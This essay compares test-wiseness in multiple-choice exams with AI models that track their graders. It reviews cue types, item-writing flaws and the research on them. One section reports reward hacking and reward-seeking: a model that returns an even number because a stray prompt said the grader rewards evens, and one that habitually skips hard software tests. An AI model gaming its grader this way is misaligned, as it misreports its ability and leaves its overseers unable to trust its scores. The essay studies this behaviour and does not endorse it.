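# Test-wiseness in educational measurement as a human precedent for AI models that track their graders

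## Test-wiseness and grader-tracking: the two ideas compared

Test-wiseness is skill at gaining marks from the way a test is made or run, as distinct from knowledge of its subject. Researchers in educational measurement, the study of how to build tests and interpret their scores, have discussed it since 1951 and run experiments on it since the 1960s. Most of this work deals with multiple-choice questions. AI safety researchers have since raised a related worry that a model trained on many tasks, each scored by an imperfect grader, may learn to aim for what the grader rewards instead of trying to do the tasks.

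In 1982, the researcher Smith discussed a test question with four possible answers: before breakfast, with meals, on a full stomach, and at bedtime. A reader can find the correct answer, "before breakfast", without seeing the question. The first three options concern food, the first and last concern the time of day, and only "before breakfast" concerns both. Test writers try to make wrong answers plausible by having each resemble the right one in some respect, so the right one tends to have something in common with each of the others. Smith gave adults only the options, and they chose correct answers more often than they would have by chance, as Yang (2000) reports in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the research.

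Test designers call the question in such an item the stem, the correct option the key and the wrong options distractors. A cue is any feature of the item that points to or away from the key without requiring knowledge of the subject. In Smith's item, the cue is the overlap. An item is susceptible to test-wiseness if a candidate who does not know the answer can use a cue to beat chance. Smith did not think overlap was always a serious flaw. Other cues, such as a key that is longer than every distractor, come from carelessness.

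### Narrow and broad definitions

Researchers most often quote the definition by Millman, Bishop and Ebel, who in 1965 described test-wiseness as a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. They added that it is "logically independent" of knowledge of the subject. Their taxonomy of strategies includes managing time, avoiding careless errors and working out what the test maker intended, all of which help candidates get the marks their knowledge should earn. It also includes shrewd guessing, reasoning from the options and using cues, which can add marks that knowledge alone would not have earned.

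Gibb, who ran the first empirical study in 1964, defined test-wiseness more narrowly, as the ability "to react profitably to the presence of secondary cues in a test". Gibb's measure had 70 history items, ten for each of seven kinds of cue. A candidate who missed the cues would have gained little from pacing the test well. In 1972, Diamond and Evans narrowed the definition further, to getting credit on multiple-choice items from extraneous clues without knowing the subject.

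Other researchers defined test-wiseness more broadly. Oakland, also in 1972, wrote that test-taking skill should produce a score "commensurate with the abilities being measured", so that a skilled candidate shows the ability he or she has and no more. Pike (1978) took a similarly broad view in *Short-Term Instruction, Testwiseness, and the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, a review of research on coaching for the SAT admissions test. He divided a score into components that depend on content and components that depend on test-wiseness, and added confidence and efficiency in taking tests as secondary components. The practical case for teaching such skills rests on this broad definition. Scruggs and Mastropieri argue in *Teaching Test-Taking Skills* that the training makes scores more accurate because students then lose points only for what they do not know.

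Whether test-wiseness distorts scores therefore depends partly on the definition. In Gibb's sense, it raises a score above what the candidate's knowledge warrants, whereas in Oakland's sense, the score is too low when the candidate lacks it. Under both definitions, two students who know the same amount can get different marks.

### Cheating, study, guessing and familiarity

Cheating breaks the rules of a test, for instance by copying from a neighbour or obtaining the items beforehand, whereas a test-wise candidate uses only what the test gives everyone. The distinction is less clear in computer-adaptive testing, where a program chooses each item according to how well the candidate has done so far. If the program allows changes to earlier answers, a candidate could miss the first items on purpose, get easier ones as a result, and correct the wrong answers at the end. This may break no written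 rule, but it defeats the way the test works. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, are willing to call a strategy for beating such tests "cheating", and warn that it can help only minutely and at the risk of disaster. Under Millman, Bishop and Ebel's definition, a ploy that the rules permit is still test-wiseness.

Partial knowledge makes test-wiseness hard to separate from study of the subject, which raises the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Students with partial knowledge may not know the answer but can rule out some options, and even an absurd option can be ruled out only by someone who knows enough to see that it is absurd. Rogers and Bateson, who studied final-year school students in British Columbia, concluded in 1991 that test-wise reasoning depends on some partial knowledge, and that students who have both do better on susceptible items than students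 who have only one of them. Millman, Bishop and Ebel had conceded much the same about deduction and most uses of cues, which fits poorly with their description of test-wiseness as "logically independent" of subject knowledge. In 1996 Rogers and Yang proposed a sensible reading, that the skill is not tied to any particular subject but much of it still needs some knowledge of the subject being tested.

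Rogers and Bateson also set out, step by step, how a skilled candidate proceeds. The candidate reads the stem and looks for the answer from knowledge. If that fails, the candidate runs through the test-wiseness strategies he or she has, looking for one that matches a cue in the item. If no cue settles the matter, the candidate strikes out whatever looks wrong and guesses among the rest. Interviews with 77 students, who thought aloud over 14 deliberately flawed items, broadly fitted this account. A total score on such a test has four parts:

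*total = answers from knowledge + lucky random guesses + answers from cues + lucky guesses among a reduced set of options*

Blind guessing, the second of these parts, takes no skill and is right a quarter of the time on four-option items, but deciding when to guess does take skill. Suppose a candidate has no idea about 20 such items. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing on all of them gains five marks on average compared with leaving them blank. Millman, Bishop and Ebel therefore count "always guess" as a test-wiseness strategy under that scoring rule, even though each guess is blind. If each wrong answer loses a third of a mark, blind guesses gain nothing on average, but a candidate who can first rule out one wrong option in each item gains a little over two marks from the same 20 guesses. Some candidates miss such gains. Oltman, Stricker and Barrows found in 1988 that low scorers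 from certain language groups tended to leave items blank on the Test of English as a Foreign Language, even though its instructions encourage guessing and state that it carries no penalty.

Familiarity with a format is the hardest of the four to separate from test-wiseness, and some researchers treat the two terms as synonyms. A candidate who has seen a type of item before spends less time working out what to do, and would gain from this even on a flawless test. People who have taken a few timed tests learn to mark skipped items and return to them. This exploits no flaw in the items, yet Millman, Bishop and Ebel include it under the use of time, while Gibb's definition leaves it out. For the comparison with AI, the useful question is whether the gain would remain if no item had a flaw. A model that has only learned to read its instructions properly is doing the task, which AI safety researchers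 don't object to.

### How a test can be reliable and less valid

Writing on reliability in the handbook *Educational Measurement* in 1951, Robert L. Thorndike expected shrewdness about when to guess and "a keen eye for secondary and extraneous cues" to help on a wide range of tests, especially badly made ones. A person carries these traits from one test to the next, so their effect on scores does not average out as luck does.

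Reliability is how consistent scores are when a measurement is repeated. In their chapter *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, in the current edition of the same handbook, Lee and Harris (2025) explain that in classical test theory a candidate's "true score" is the average score they would get over many repetitions with comparable forms of the test. Measurement error is the difference between that average and the score they actually get. The word "true" is misleading, because the average need not reflect what the candidate knows. If cues raise someone's score by four marks every time, those four marks are part of the true score.

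The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint code for the testing profession, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. A test's construct is the knowledge or ability it is meant to measure, such as achievement in mathematics. Construct-irrelevant variance means consistent differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. Reading skill can produce it on a mathematics test, and test-wiseness can produce it on almost any test with flawed items.

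A small calculation shows how a test can become more valid but less reliable. Suppose that the variance of its scores, a measure of how widely they spread, comes from three unrelated sources: 60 units from knowledge, 20 from test-wiseness and 20 from luck. Reliability is the consistent share of the total, (60 + 20) / 100, or 0.80, while the share due to knowledge is only 0.60. If the designers remove every cue and nothing else changes, reliability falls to 60 / 80, or 0.75, and the share due to knowledge rises to the same 0.75. Lee and Harris make the general point for modern test theory that systematic bias can reduce validity without reducing reliability. Where the variance of the bias enters the coefficient, they say, it should count as true-score variance and raise reliability. The calculation assumes that knowledge and test-wiseness are unrelated. If using cues effectively requires partial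 knowledge, as Rogers and Bateson found, some of the 20 units carry information about the construct, and the loss of validity is smaller.

Whether test-wiseness adds to the true score or to error also depends on what counts as a repetition of the test, and Lee and Harris stress that no single definition is correct. If one teacher writes every form and always makes the key the longest option, the gain from noticing this recurs on every form and becomes part of the true score. If each form is written by a different teacher with different habits, the gain varies from form to form and counts as error. Across many writers, only the flaws they share add to the true score.

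Some direct evidence supports Thorndike's premise that the trait lasts. Crehan, Slakter and Koehler (1974), in *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness*, measured the use of four kinds of cue among students in grades 5 to 11. They observed 539 of them twice, two years apart, and found that test-wiseness was a stable characteristic, although it generally increased with time.

The claim about validity has proved harder to confirm. Romberg (1977), in *The Effects of Test-Taking Skills and Attitudes on Validity of Standardized Achievement*, reasoned that training should reduce the differences in scores that test-wiseness causes. Achievement scores should then agree better with an outside measure of achievement, for which the study used teachers' report-card marks in reading. Teachers gave 401 fourth-graders nineteen weekly practice tests, and another 410 served as a control group. The trained children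 did better on a test of test-wiseness, but the two groups' difference in how well achievement scores matched teachers' marks was significant only at the .07 level, short of the conventional .05. The training also appears not to have reduced differences in test-wiseness, as the argument required, since scores on the test-wiseness measure were more spread out afterward. That measure was itself unreliable, so the result is only weak evidence for or against Thorndike's claim.

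### From test-takers to trained models

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI models, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that checks code, another AI model or a person. Training responds only to the score, so when a grader gives a high score to a bad answer, training strengthens whatever produced that answer.

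Grader-tracking is a policy of acting on what the grader is expected to reward, which can differ from what the task calls for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures a form of this called reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4.

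Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting high reward by exploiting a fault in the grading instead of doing the task. A model can hack out of narrow habit. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, without any reasoning about how it earns reward. A reward-seeker, however, may behave perfectly as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. This makes it hard to detect, because while it is being graded it can look just like a model that behaves well for the right reasons.

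Students differ in a similar way. A student who always picks the longest option is following a rule about items and need not think about the examiner, while one who asks what the examiner wants to hear is closer to a reward-seeker. Millman, Bishop and Ebel's taxonomy also covers this second approach, with the advice to answer "as the test constructor intended". The odd-number case still differs from Rogers and Bateson's account of the skilled candidate, who turns to cues only after knowledge has run out, because the model gave up a correct answer it could easily have given.

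Faults in a grader can last because the people responsible for them do not notice them. Carter (1986), in *Test-Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, collected seventh-graders' comments on a test built to illustrate faulty items. The students were quite good at working out answers from secondary clues, and teachers' comments suggested that the teachers did not know they were providing such clues.

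How much a learner can gain from such faults depends on whether graders share them. If every grader errs in its own way, the learner has to study each one afresh or do the task. If many graders err in the same direction, for example by favouring long answers, a single policy of exploiting the error could raise the learner's scores on all their tasks, including tasks it has never practised. Schools have tested something close to this for generations, with students who sit hundreds of tests by dozens of teachers. The human record shows that one such policy can work everywhere only if test makers make similar errors, students carry the skill from one test to another, and the extra marks are worth having.

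## The flaws that recur across exams and why item writers share them

Millman, Bishop and Ebel's 1965 taxonomy, which Yang reproduces, divides test-wiseness strategies into two parts. Those in Part I work regardless of who made the test or its purpose. Part II strategies depend on the test maker, so a candidate can use them only after some experience of that maker's tests, or of tests with a similar purpose and format.

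### The 1965 taxonomy

| Part | Group | What the candidate does | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Independent of the test maker | Use of time | Works fast, keeps to a schedule, marks skipped items and returns to them | Saves marks that knowledge should earn |
| I | Error avoidance | Reads directions and items closely, asks the examiner where the rules permit, checks answers | Saves marks |
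| I | Guessing | Guesses whenever the scoring rule makes it pay | Adds marks |
| I | Deduction | Strikes out options known to be wrong, compares options, takes information from other items | Adds marks |
| II. Dependent on the test maker | Reading the maker's intent | Answers as the maker meant, at the level of sophistication the maker expects | Saves marks |
| II | Use of cues | Finds the habits that set this maker's keys apart from the distractors | Adds marks |

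Candidates can rule out some options by deduction, using only logic and what they already know. When an item has a single right answer, two options that imply each other must both be wrong, and at most one of two contradictory options can be right. A candidate who knows that two of the statements in an item are true can consider only the options that include both.

In the cue-use section of their taxonomy, Millman, Bishop and Ebel list eight habits by which a test maker may give away the correct answer. For example, the test maker may make it longer than the wrong ones, qualify it more carefully, put it in a favourite position or phrase it in familiar words. Four of the habits are listed with their opposites in brackets (the correct answer may be longer or shorter, for instance), so the candidate has to find out which way a particular test maker leans. On this view, "pick the longest option"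 is a rule for one examiner's tests, which the candidate learns from that examiner's old papers. But if most test makers lengthen the correct answer, the rule also works on a stranger's test, and in practice it belongs in Part I of the taxonomy, with the strategies that don't depend on who wrote the test. Whether most of them do has to be checked against real tests, because the taxonomy only lists habits a test maker may have.

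### How each cue gets into a test

A question that asks "Why do ships carry ballast?" might offer the options "to go faster", "to save fuel", "to keep out rats" and "to lower the centre of gravity, so that a lightly loaded ship rights itself after rolling". The key is the longest option because it is the only one the writer may have to defend. If a student can show that it is not quite true, the writer has to drop the item or concede the argument, so the writer adds reasons and qualifications to it. The distractors stay short because nobody protests that they are too vague. In *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, a study of veterinary exams, Rush, Rankin and White (2016) attribute the flaw to this wish for an indisputable answer and note that experienced writers commit it as well as novices.

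The same caution leads item writers to use specific determiners, the measurement field's name for words such as "always" and "never" that tend to mark a statement as true or false. For an item on which statement about antibiotics is correct, a writer might list the options "they always cure a fever", "they never cause side effects", "every infection responds to them" and "they can kill some kinds of bacteria". A distractor has to be definitely false, and the quickest way to make a plausible claim false is to say that it holds without exception. The key has to be definitely true, so the writer adds "some" or "can". These words can help a candidate even when they don't identify the key. Suppose that an option containing "always" is the key only one time in ten. Striking it out of a four-option item raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 30%. The cue should be weaker in subjects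 with many universal truths, such as geometry, where the angles of a flat triangle always add up to 180 degrees.

When an option resembles the stem, it is often because both use the vocabulary of the subject. "Which instrument do seismologists use to record earthquakes?" is easy to answer if the options are a barometer, an altimeter, a hydrometer and a seismograph. The writer thinks of the question and its answer together, often in the words of a single textbook sentence, and then has to look elsewhere for distractors. Rush and colleagues count a key word repeated from the stem as one kind of grammatical clue.

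The other kind is a mismatch of syntax between the stem and the distractors. In "A plant that completes its life in one year is an ...", followed by "biennial", "perennial", "annual" and "conifer", only "annual" fits the article "an". A writer who drafts the stem with the key in mind will notice if the key does not fit. The writer adds the distractors later and may never check each one against the stem.

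Item writers produce similar and opposite options partly because they run out of ideas. Suppose an item asks what sodium gives off when it reacts with water, and offers "steam", "water vapour", "chlorine" and "hydrogen". Steam and water vapour are the same thing, so a candidate can reject both. The writer needed a third distractor and reworded an existing one. Absurd options are often fillers too, and Rush and colleagues connect implausible distractors with the wish to give every item the same number of options.

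Item writers tend to include the opposite of the key as an option, because it is usually the first wrong answer that comes to mind. An item on rising air might offer "it cools", "it warms", "it turns into oxygen" and "it loses its weight". A student can deduce only that the first two options are not both right; both could be wrong. A test-wise student also assumes that one of the two is the key, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50% if the assumption holds. That assumption relies on the writers' habit, not on logic. The taxonomy therefore lists contradictory options twice, under deduction in Part I and under the test maker's habits in Part II.

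One item can also give away the answer to another. For example, question 4 might ask for the year of the Great Fire of London, while question 19 asks, "After the fire of 1666 destroyed the old cathedral, who designed the new St Paul's?" Each item may be sound on its own, and writers tend to compose and check items one at a time, so they can miss a flaw that appears only when somebody reads the whole test as a candidate does.

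The position of the correct answer is a cue independent of wording. A writer who asks for the largest planet might list Mars, Saturn, Jupiter and Venus, placing the answer third because putting it first feels like giving it away and putting it last feels nearly as conspicuous. *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of work by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, describes this as a general tendency. People hiding something and people looking for it both tend to avoid positions that draw attention, which in a row of options are the two ends.

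### Convergence: when good distractors point to the key

Most of these cues would disappear if writers took more care. Smith's work in the early 1980s dealt with one that care can make worse, the overlap, or convergence, between the key and distractors written to resemble it. Writers tend to produce such distractors by changing one part of the key at a time.

An item might ask in which city and year Britain and the United States signed the treaty that ended the War of Independence. The key is "Paris, 1783". Changing the year gives "Paris, 1763", and changing the city gives "London, 1783" and "Madrid, 1783". A reader who sees only these four options can count that Paris is the most common city and 1783 the most common year, and only the key combines them. The distractors differ from the key in different ways, so on the whole they have less in common with one another than with the key.

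Smith's example with "before breakfast" works in the same way, with food and time as the two features:

| Option | Options that share a feature with it | Number shared |
|---|---|---|
| Before breakfast | With meals (food), on a full stomach (food), at bedtime (time) | 3 |
| With meals | Before breakfast (food), on a full stomach (food) | 2 |
| On a full stomach | Before breakfast (food), with meals (food) | 2 |
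| At bedtime | Before breakfast (time) | 1 |

The count depends on how the reader sorts the options. Someone who thinks "with meals" also fixes a time would find that it too overlaps with all three others, leaving a tie. Choosing between two options is still much better than choosing among four.

Smith's adults beat chance on such items without seeing the stems, but they may not have used convergence. They could have chosen the longest option or remembered something about taking medicine. Smith's other finding is better evidence that people can use the cue. High-school students he trained in the convergence strategy scored significantly higher on SAT verbal items than students trained in other test-taking skills. Both groups had practice and an instructor's attention, so neither can easily explain the difference. Yang reports both results without their sizes, so they are evidence that the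 cue exists in professionally made items, but not that it is worth many marks.

White and Zammarelli also noticed Smith's pattern, which they found in multiple-choice intelligence tests and described in *Convergence principles* (1981). They used set theory to state three rules for deducing the right answer from the options alone, applied the rules to two tests, and ran an experiment whose results supported the idea. By the time *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) appeared, convergence was a standard enough cue to fill one of the six subtests in a new measure of test-wiseness. The 39 entering medical students who took it averaged about 65% across all six cues on each of its two forms.

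Smith (1998), in *Multiple-Choice Answers*, later invited readers to try to answer five items from Ohio's high-school graduation test without the stems. In one, the options are $60.84, $38.57, $13.22 and $25.35. The stem describes a car repair bill of $92.56, with $31.72 for parts and the rest for 2.4 hours of labour, and asks for the hourly charge. The key is $25.35, and each distractor results from a particular mistake. A student who subtracts the parts but forgets to divide gets $60.84, one who divides the whole bill gets $38.57, and one who divides the cost of the parts gets $13.22. As a result, the two smallest amounts add up to $38.57, and $60.84 is exactly 2.4 times $25.35, so only the key has a simple relation to all the others. Few candidates would spot this pattern in an exam, but it shows how closely distractors can depend on the key.

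The rule also works on a second item, which asks test-takers to convert 7 grams to kilograms. The options are 7000, 0.0007, 0.007 and 2 kilograms. The key, 0.007, resembles 0.0007 in being a small decimal, and 7000 in being 7 with the decimal point moved three places.

In two of the other items, convergence points to the wrong answer. One is about a difference in rainfall, with the options 2 5/8, 3 3/8, 3 7/8 and 2 7/8 inches. The whole numbers 2 and 3 and the fraction 7/8 each appear twice, so the rule points to 2 7/8 or 3 7/8, but the key is 2 5/8. The other is about which document first outlawed slavery. Its options are the Declaration of Independence, the Constitution, the Bill of Rights and the key, the Northwest Ordinance, which is the odd one out. Five items are far too few to estimate how often the rule works, but these two show that a writer can avoid the cue without making the distractors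 absurd, for instance by having them share features with one another. In the treaty item, the options "Paris, 1783", "Paris, 1763", "London, 1783" and "London, 1763" would use each city and each year twice, so convergence would not favor any of them.

Convergence can also occur across several items. Powers and Leung found in 1995 that high-school seniors could score above chance on SAT reading questions without seeing the passage. According to Yang, one of the students' methods was to choose answers consistent with the other questions and options about the same passage. Item writers can hardly avoid this entirely, because the keys to all the questions on a passage must agree with the same text.

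### Shared and idiosyncratic flaws

How much a cue helps a candidate depends on its cue validity, the probability that an option with the cue is the key, compared with chance. On a four-option item, chance is 25%. Rush and colleagues cite earlier research which found that when standardized exams offered "all of the above", it was the right answer 52% of the time, about twice as often as a blind guess would be.

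A flaw is shared if it gives away answers in the same way in many test makers' work, and idiosyncratic if it is peculiar to one. Suppose every writer of four-option items makes the longest option the correct answer 40% of the time. Picking the longest option then beats chance by 15 percentage points on every test, including a student's first test from a new teacher. Now suppose half the writers make the longest option correct 40% of the time and the other half, perhaps because they were warned about it, do so only 10% of the time. The average is (40 + 10) / 2, or 25%, so picking the longest option does no better than chance across writers.

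In the second case, a student who knows the writer can still use the flaws. On tests by the first half of the writers, the student picks the longest option and gains 15 points. On tests by the second half, the student avoids the longest option and guesses among the other three, each correct 30% of the time, for a gain of 5 points. If the tests come equally from the two halves, the average gain is 10 points. But the student has to learn which kind of writer made each test, and that knowledge doesn't help with the next unknown writer.

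Item writers share habits only to a degree. Suppose a cue marks the correct answer 40% of the time for 70% of writers and 10% of the time for the other 30%. Its average validity is then 31%, and a test-taker who always follows it gains 6 points over the 25% expected from guessing. A single rule for all tests can therefore work despite many exceptions, but each writer with the opposite habit reduces the gain.

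Writers can share a flaw without copying one another because they face the same problem. They must be able to defend the key but not the distractors, which is a reason to expect long keys and sweeping distractors in any subject. They also want the distractors to be plausible, which makes convergence likely. One teacher's preference for making B the correct answer has no such common cause, so there is no reason to expect it in other teachers.

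### What counts of flawed items reveal

Rush and colleagues examined all 1,925 exam items given to third-year veterinary students at Kansas State University in one academic year. Fifty faculty members had written the items for 46 exams in 16 courses. Two of the researchers independently rated each item for flaws and settled their disagreements by discussion. Only 28.8% of the items had no flaws, and 37.3% had more than one.

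The table gives the flaws in the multiple-choice items, grouped by the effect that Rush and colleagues expected. An item could have several.

| Flaws expected to make an item easier | Share of items | Flaws expected to make an item harder | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible distractors | 23% | Awkward stem | 29% |
| Key is the longest option | 21% | Options form a series of true-or-false statements | 17% |
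| Grammatical clues | 15% | Negative stem ("which is not ...") | 12% |
| Absolute terms | 6% | Vague terms ("often", "sometimes") | 11% |
| Mutually exclusive distractors | 3% | Unfocused question | 9% |
| "All of the above" | 2% | Misleading or superfluous matter in the stem | 5% |
| | | "None of the above" | 2% |
| | | Combined answers ("A and C") | 1% |

The most common flaw, an awkward stem, gives no clue to the answer and may make a well-prepared student lose marks. An exam can therefore have many flawed items but few usable cues. The flaws on the right of the table don't help a candidate looking for a rule for guessing answers.

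The frequency of a giveaway flaw does not show its cue validity, or how reliably it points to the key. The key was the longest option in 21% of the items. Most items had four options and nearly all the rest had five, so the key would be the longest in about 23% of them even if length were unrelated to correctness. The raters may have marked only the cases where the key was conspicuously long. To know whether picking the longest option would have helped, one would also need to know how often a distractor stood out in the same way, which the list of flaws does not include. The inference is safer for grammatical clues and absurd distractors, because those flaws themselves rule out wrong options.

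The counts also pool the work of all 50 writers. A figure of 21% could mean that everyone writes a long key now and then, or that ten people do it constantly and the others hardly ever. A student who moved to another college could count on the habit only if it were widespread. All 50 writers also worked at one institution, so they may have learned to write items from the same examples. Still, people in very different settings seem to have noticed the best-known habits. TD Magazine's *Better Tests* (1987) warned people who write tests for workplace training, rather than for schools or colleges, that the longest option tends to be correct and that keys tend to end up in the middle. This is a trade magazine's advice rather than a count.

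### Hiding the key in the middle

Position is the easiest cue to measure, because anyone with an answer key can count how often each position is correct. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess where*, found that people who write a single question prefer middle positions for the key over the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1. For a four-option item, a ratio of 3 to 1 would put the key second or third 75% of the time. If the two middle positions were equally popular, a candidate who always answered B would be right about 37.5% of the time at that ratio, and 40% at 4 to 1. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, add that writers are little aware of the tendency, if at all. This fits Carter's finding that teachers did not know they were supplying clues through their wording.

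When test takers guess, they tend to choose the middle positions, where item writers also tend to place the correct answer. On a typical four-option test, about 55% of the wrong answers they choose are in the two central positions, compared with an expected 50%. Attali and Bar-Hillel found that items with the correct answer in the middle are therefore easier and distinguish strong students from weak ones less well.

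Real exams offer much less of this advantage, because many test makers even out the positions of the keys before printing. Ajeigbe and Afolabi (2013), in *A Study of Item Response and Anchor Bias in Economics Objective Tests*, cite research by Attali and Bar-Hillel in which 52% of keys on four-option tests and 64% on five-option tests were in middle positions. Chance would give 50% and 60%, since two of four positions and three of five are in the middle. A candidate who always chose one particular middle position on the four-option tests would be right about 26% of the time, hardly better than the 25% expected from blind guessing. Ajeigbe and Afolabi also counted keys in two Nigerian economics exams from 2002 to 2006 and found 49.2% in the middle on the four-option exam and 60.4% on the five-option exam. They concluded that the makers of the five-option exam were biased towards the middle,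 but 60.4% is almost exactly what chance would produce.

The veterinary exams showed no bias either. On four-option items, positions A to D held 25.1%, 25.8%, 23.9% and 25.1% of the keys. However, *Does the Response Options Placement Provide Clues to the Correct Answers* (2022), a systematic review of standardized and teacher-made tests, found that keys are often unevenly distributed across positions. Many item writers appear to favor the middle positions when they write an item, but this affects the exam candidates see only if nobody rearranges the options afterwards.

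A later study, *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items* (2021), questioned part of this account. If students often pick middle options when they are wrong, they may be looking for the key there, or the most tempting distractors may be there. The study tested this on 8,800 five-option items from the Chilean university entrance exam, using candidates' answers from 2016 to 2020. An item's strongest distractor, the wrong option that the most candidates chose, was most often at C and least often at E. Distractors that fewer than 5% of candidates chose were most often at E and least often at C. The pattern held in all four subject areas and in every year, and also appeared in a smaller collection of items from other countries.

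Measuring a distractor's strength by how many people choose it is circular, because a general liking for C would make every distractor at C look strong. The study therefore repeated the analysis using only distractors that beat the next one by at least five percentage points, which is more than position alone usually contributes, and the bias remained. This bias can account for some of what test takers do, but it does not explain why writers put the key in the middle, so Attali and Bar-Hillel's finding about writers stands.

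The Chilean data also suggest that writers probably list distractors in the order they think of them, starting with the most plausible, and that nobody shuffles them later. The last option is then often the one the writer added to complete the set. Professional item writers share this habit on a test that decides university admission, and it breaks no established rule, since guides to item writing had given no specific advice about where to put distractors. A candidate who has no idea of the answer could use the pattern by eliminating E first. The gain is uncertain, because E can also be the key, and candidates with some knowledge of the subject may reject the weak distractor anyway.

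### A cue that students do not seem to use

Writers may also share flaws that no candidate has noticed. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, asked whether keys are more common concepts than distractors. In a question with the options Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, for example, Paris is the most common concept because people have written far more about it. For each item, they took the options without the stem, retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest to them in meaning, and assigned each passage to the option it resembled most. The option with the most passages counted as the most prevalent.

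They applied this to three sets of university exam questions, two in biopsychology and one in immunopharmacology, and to a public set of school science questions. Always choosing the most prevalent option beat chance on all four, but by very different amounts:

| Question set | Chance | Most prevalent option is the key | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, three options | 33.3% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
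| Biopsychology, four options | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| Immunopharmacology | 25.0% | 27.4% | 2.4 |
| School science | 25.0% | 34.0% | 9.0 |

The smallest gain could easily be due to chance. The largest comes from the school science questions. Paid online workers, mostly not experts in the subject, wrote the distractors for these questions or accepted suggestions from a simple computer model. Specialist textbooks gave results similar to Wikipedia's. In a broader collection that included news articles and forum threads, keys were not consistently more prevalent than distractors, so the cue depends on the texts used.

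People do not seem to notice this cue. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 English speakers the options without the stems and asked which term the largest number of people would recognise. For most of the question sets, they did not rate the keys as more recognisable than the distractors, and in some sets they rated the more prevalent terms as less recognisable. Students also did no better on exam items whose keys were more prevalent. A word that appears often in an encyclopedia is evidently not always a familiar one, since writers seldom explain what everyone knows. A program that can search millions of passages can use the cue, but a student in an exam room probably cannot.

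Even this flaw is only partly shared. Zotos and colleagues had several AI models write new distractors for the same questions and keys. With distractors from three Qwen models, the most prevalent option was the key up to 14 percentage points more often than chance. With distractors from Gemma 4-31B and GPT-OSS-120B, the rate ranged from 5.6 points below chance to 1.2 points above it. A candidate who had learned to choose the most prevalent option on the questions with Qwen distractors would have lost marks by doing the same on most of those with distractors from the other two models.

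## Whether test-wiseness is one general skill or many specific ones

Flaws that many test makers share help only students who carry the skill of exploiting them from one test to the next. That skill may generalize across subjects, cues or item formats, and evidence for one kind of generality is not evidence for the others. A student who has learned in history to look for correct answers that are longer than the other options may not do so in biology. The same student may not notice grammatical slips that give away an answer, and may have no comparable trick for essays.

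Thorndike described both a general keenness for cues and lasting traits tied to particular types of test or item. In 1988 the researcher Benson summarized the work done since then, concluding that test-wiseness has several dimensions, is specific to item format but general across subjects, and persists over time. Yang thinks that research tends to support this summary but that the evidence is not yet sufficient. The support is much stronger for some of these four claims than for others.

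### How researchers measure the skill

Researchers separate test-wiseness from knowledge by writing items that nobody can answer from knowledge. For example, an item might ask for the main purpose of the fictitious Corvane Harbour Act of 1388, with the options "to raise an army", "to reform the courts", "to deepen the harbour" and "to ban foreign books". The only clue is that the correct option repeats the word "harbour" from the question. One correct answer could be a lucky guess, so ten items with the same cue are more informative. Someone guessing blindly would get two or three right on average, and seven or more only about once in 300 attempts.

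Gibb's 1964 test followed this plan for its seven cues. The key might resemble the stem, be longer than the distractors, be more precise, or be the only option that fitted the grammar. The distractors might be absurd or contain sweeping words such as "always", or another item might give the answer away. The items covered history that was new to the students. Of the 193 college students who took the test, the 101 who had been trained in test-wiseness scored significantly higher than the 92 who had not. This is some evidence that the test measures a skill people can learn. Sarnacki, who reviewed the field in 1979, considered Gibb's test the best measure available.

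Some strategies are harder to measure because they don't lead to a single answer. For example, a candidate who rules out two similar options must still guess between the two that remain. Yang, using a modified version of a test by Rogers and Bateson, gave the point for either remaining option, so a blind guesser earned it half the time. Absurd options raise another difficulty because spotting them takes some knowledge. Rogers and Bateson put very familiar wrong options into otherwise obscure items, so the items required only a little knowledge, which nearly every student had.

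Rogers and Bateson also checked whether high scorers on their test really used the strategies. They interviewed the 36 highest and 41 lowest scorers in a sample of 936 students and found that the high scorers applied the strategies much more often. The test therefore separated the two extremes, although its low reliability shows that it ranked the students in between very poorly.

### Across subjects

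Millman's 1966 research offers the most direct evidence on whether test-wiseness varies by school subject. He wrote four tests for high-school and college students. The first covered correct answers that stood out from the wrong options, such as by being longer or more carefully qualified. The second covered correct answers that resembled the question, the third covered when guessing is worthwhile, and the fourth covered deduction. Each test drew equally on English literature, mathematics, history, political science and biology, and used content that students could not be expected to know.

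This design suits the multitrait-multimethod approach, which Campbell and Fiske had introduced in 1959. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and compares the correlations. Here the four test-taking skills were the traits and the school subjects were the methods. If students carry a skill from subject to subject, those who use a cue well in history items should also use it well in biology items. If the skill is specific to a subject, a student's results on all the history items should be similar, whichever cue they contain. Millman found that the subject made little difference.

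The result shows that students can look for cues in any subject, but not that they benefit equally in all of them. Researchers use obscure items so that a student who knows some history has no advantage. On an ordinary exam, that student can spot more of the absurd options in history than in chemistry, and can more often tell when two options mean the same thing. Yang interviewed 23 test-wise and 17 test-naive Chinese students and found that the test-wise ones were more persistent in looking for cues and more knowledgeable academically. A student who habitually looks for cues can therefore gain many more marks in one subject than in another.

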